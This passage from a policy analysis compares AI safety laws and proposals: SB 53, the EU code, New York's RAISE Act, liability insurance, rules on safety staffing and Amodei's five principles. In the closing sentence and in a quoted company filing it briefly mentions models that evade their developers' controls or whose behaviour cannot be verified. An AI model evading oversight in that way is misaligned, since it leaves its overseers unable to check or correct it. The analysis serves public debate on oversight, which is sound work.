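California's law, SB 53, takes a lighter approach. Developers write and publish their own safety plans, and the state can penalise developers who don't follow them, but no official has to approve a plan first. Ziosi and colleagues support this as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a way to address the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

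### Making developers or their insurers pay

Liability law makes a company pay after an accident but doesn't prescribe tests in advance, so it leaves the choice of methods to the people who know most about them. It works only if the company can pay and the victims can prove their case, and neither is likely in a great catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance could help with the first problem, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless developers more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. Suppose an insurer would have to pay $10 billion for an accident, and outside audits would reduce the chance of one from 2% to 1% a year. The audits would save the insurer $100 million a year in expected claims, so it could offer a large discount to a developer that accepts them.

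Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard, and he gives examples of both outcomes. Some insurers have written safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

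Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that the largest AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, each would want the others to be careful. A developer could not meet the requirement by using an insurer it alone owned. He thinks a broad requirement covering everyday failures would do less good, because customers and courts already punish those.

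Pricing is the most serious difficulty, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a premium from. A very large catastrophe could also leave an insurer without enough money to pay claims. Trout has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research. Insurance seems more promising as an addition to safety rules than as a replacement for them. An insurer might raise the premium after a developer dispersed its testers, but only if it found out and thought the testers had been useful.

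### How strict should a minimum be?

Tsoy's model of a single AI supplier and its competing business customers also covers regulation. In the model, the supplier can do safety training that benefits every customer, and each customer can do more on its own version. A regulator could set a minimum for the supplier's training or for the safety of the finished products.

When customers pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the supplier, which keeps only part of the benefit, does this fraction of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit:

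φ^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the supplier's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the customers' work, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the supplier does only a quarter of the best amount.

In this case, a legal minimum anywhere between the supplier's own choice and the best amount increases the industry's total profit, because the customers gain more than the supplier loses. Tsoy finds that neither kind of minimum ever reduces the total amount of safety training. But a very strict minimum can cost the supplier so much that it leaves the market, or make the finished products so expensive to train that customers stop using AI. Fines for accidents also increase safety training but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both but need public money.

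Using an earlier model, Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules could make AI less safe. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to how the earlier model treated costs, competition and bargaining. Since both results depend on such modelling choices, neither is strong evidence about real developers.

Tsoy's main model assumes a regulator that enforces its rules perfectly. It excludes catastrophes and leaves harm to consumers from accidents out of its measure of market benefits. Including those harms would strengthen the case for a high minimum, while imperfect enforcement would weaken it. The model gives a reason to expect that some compulsory safety spending would pay for itself, but it doesn't establish how much the law should require.

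### What the laws now require

The European Union, California and New York have the best-known laws on advanced AI models. Illinois has passed one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
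| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European duties on the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the code of practice, but those that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show this in some other way.

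SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with reasons, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries matter because a law that applied only to released models would have missed the attacks of 2026, which, as MacCarthy and Beier stress, came from models still in development.

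The American penalties are far below the $250 million needed to deter the developer in the earlier example, which could skip a month of tests with a one-in-five chance of getting caught. A European fine of 3% on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, which is enough if the Commission is willing to impose it in full. A company publicly found to have broken the law could also lose customers and staff, which would make the American laws a stronger deterrent than their fines alone.

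### Would these laws have stopped a safety-team cut?

The European code comes closest. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, as well as enough independence. They also agree not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. A signatory that left its risk assessors without computing power could struggle to show that it had complied. But the code sets no minimum for these resources, and it might not cover a research team working on far more capable future models, as Superalignment did. The code would probably expose some cuts to European regulators, though not necessarily to the public, and might prevent an extreme one.

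Under SB 53, a cut to a safety team could become public if the developer's framework described the team. For example, if a framework gave the head of safety the power to block a release, a developer that removed this power would have to publish the change and explain it. But the law would not require a developer to disclose the closure of a team that its framework never mentioned. OpenAI promised computing power to Superalignment outside its safety framework, so SB 53 might not cover a similar promise today. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and a developer could break this rule by publicly relying on a team it had already closed.

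SB 53 does offer protection against dismissal to some employees who assess or manage severe risks, but it does not cover sharing information with a private testing organisation. That gap probably left the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 unprotected.

New York's law would work much like California's for a developer that changed its framework. It would not stop managers from moving safety staff to other groups, and its deadline for reporting incidents would not apply to cuts to safety staff that had not yet led to an incident.

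A public share sale can reveal things that safety laws do not. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning, in its filing for such a sale, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks, and investors can sue companies that mislead them. But these rules protect investors, so a safety-team cut that raised profits and endangered only outsiders might never count as important enough to disclose.

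### Washington and the state laws

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so his administration has also sought legislation from Congress.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the federal government would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

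The exchange could be good or bad for safety teams. Regular audits could reveal cuts to a developer's testing time that might go unnoticed under SB 53. But if auditors looked only at finished models, they would learn little about staff, and the public could lose the disclosures that California requires.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In September, senators on the Commerce Committee were negotiating their own proposal. Gold and Wu (2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the AI companies. Later that month, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December, there was still no new law (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

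Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the administration will veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

### Rules about safety staff

Legislators could also regulate safety staffing directly. The table shows which kinds of cut four possible rules would bring to light.

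| Rule | Layoffs | Team closed, members moved | Fewer chips | Loss of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish headcount and budget | Yes | Only if listed by team | Only if the budget includes chips | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up |
| Give notice before closing a team | Only if the whole team goes | Yes, in advance | No | No |
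| Place independent evaluators inside | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

**Publishing headcount** would take little effort, and it would replace the guesswork in today's estimates. But a developer could raise its figure by giving more people the title of safety engineer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that managers who must report one number will tend to improve that number, perhaps instead of improving testing. Legislators could reduce the problem by also asking for the figures on computing power and testing time that a proper study of safety teams would need. They should be cautious about setting a minimum number of staff, because nobody knows the right number and AI tools may soon do much of the testing.

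Whistleblower protection can bring out facts that reporting forms don't cover, such as a manager telling testers to stop looking. But it depends on someone being willing to risk their career, and the law can't do much about colleagues or future employers who hold the disclosure against them. An obvious improvement would be to protect employees who share information with an evaluator their company has appointed, with limits to keep technical secrets from spreading further. That might have covered part of what Tomek Korbak says he was doing with METR.

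A rule could require a developer to give a regulator 60 days' notice before closing a safety team, explain why and name the people who will take over each task. American employers with at least 100 workers must already generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, though a team of 30 is too small to trigger that requirement. Notice would have given outsiders time to ask who would continue the Superalignment team's work at OpenAI, but it would not have kept the team's leaders there. The conditions that California's attorney general negotiated with OpenAI also require notice of some changes to its safety committee.

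If developers have to give notice only when they cut a safety team, managers might let the team shrink through resignations instead, or never create one. A notice rule should therefore cover tasks as well as teams. If a developer's plan includes testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the developer should have to report when nobody is responsible for that testing any longer.

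Independent evaluators with access to staff and records could notice all of these changes, including those that managers call routine. Requiring them would cost more than the other rules and create a security risk, since more people would know a developer's secrets. The Gujarat trial suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the evaluators. They would also need permission to publish their findings, or at least to send them to a regulator.

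Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding the habitually critical people they call "curmudgeons". None of these four rules would do either. Their evidence comes from past disasters, so it can't show how much such posts reduce risk, but it is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where several teams closed after losing their leaders. A law could require a head of safety who reports to the board and whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone. This would do little good if the board always sided with the chief executive.

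### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law based on five principles. Stanton gives the details:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the dangers whenever it began training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or began using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
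- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each frontier model. The government could block its release, internal use or training, following a set procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each developer with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen put the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days.
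- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei does not want to stop AI development. He believes people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. He also still believes in a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and push others to copy them. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

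This mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that help with recruitment. The mechanism is less likely to work for a practice that would delay a product by a year.

Anthropic already follows some of the principles voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research that would improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests the law should require. The difference is consistent with the argument that a company will limit its voluntary precautions while its rivals are free to take fewer.

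The embedded evaluators would do the most to expose a safety-team cut, but the testing requirement might do more to prevent one, because a developer that had to satisfy outside testers would need staff to find and fix problems beforehand. None of the five principles, as Amodei states them, sets a minimum for safety staff or requires notice before a developer closes a safety team.

### Is it regulatory capture?

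Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. He made the same charge in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of frightening people to win rules that would hurt startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called that criticism "perplexing". The Decoder connected the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53.

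The complaint is right that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If following the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $20 million would spend all of it. But a law can exempt small companies. For a company at California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same cost would be 4%, a real burden but one that most companies of that size could survive. Amodei's proposals also apply to frontier models, not the custom models that Sacks mentions.

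Amodei told critics in August 2026 that the effect depends on what the regulation contains. Fortune (2026) reports that he said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". That fairly describes the waiting period, which would first hold back the company with the strongest new model. It describes the testing and evaluators less well, because their cost would probably rise more slowly than a company's revenue.

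Exempting every small developer would leave some dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and change. A threshold based on what a model can do would leave fewer dangerous gaps than one based on revenue, but it would bring back some of the burden on small companies.

Sacks would instead have developers take responsibility for safety. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". His warning about fixed costs is useful for designing a law, but relying on developers again means relying on promises they can rewrite. Amodei and Sacks also both have something to gain, since rules could protect the company Amodei runs from competition and Sacks invests in AI. It is therefore better to judge each proposal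 by who would pay for it and who could change it than by its supporters' motives.

### Reforms outside the AI companies

A different approach is to spend less effort controlling developers and more preparing everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They value existing institutions for the stability they provide, but also want serious reforms to them.

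Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They would ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people treat such limits as proof that AI will change little, and others assume that a superintelligent AI will remove them. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their criticism matters for the design of safety rules because delay also harms the people whom a new technology would have helped.

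They favour many defences at once against the dangers of AI, and aligning the models is only one of them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For example, hospitals could fix weaknesses in their software before an AI model finds them, and laboratories could check DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a law that binds four or five American companies can't be the main protection for long, however well it preserves their safety teams. Amodei's plan depends more on the most dangerous abilities staying with a few developers for a while. Since nobody knows how long that will last, governments have reason both to regulate developers and to strengthen defences elsewhere. Fixing security flaws in a hospital's software helps protect it whether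 an attacker's model comes from a careful developer, one that has closed its safety team, or one that no law covers. It does less to help a developer notice that a model is evading its controls, which still requires staff with the time and authority to look.
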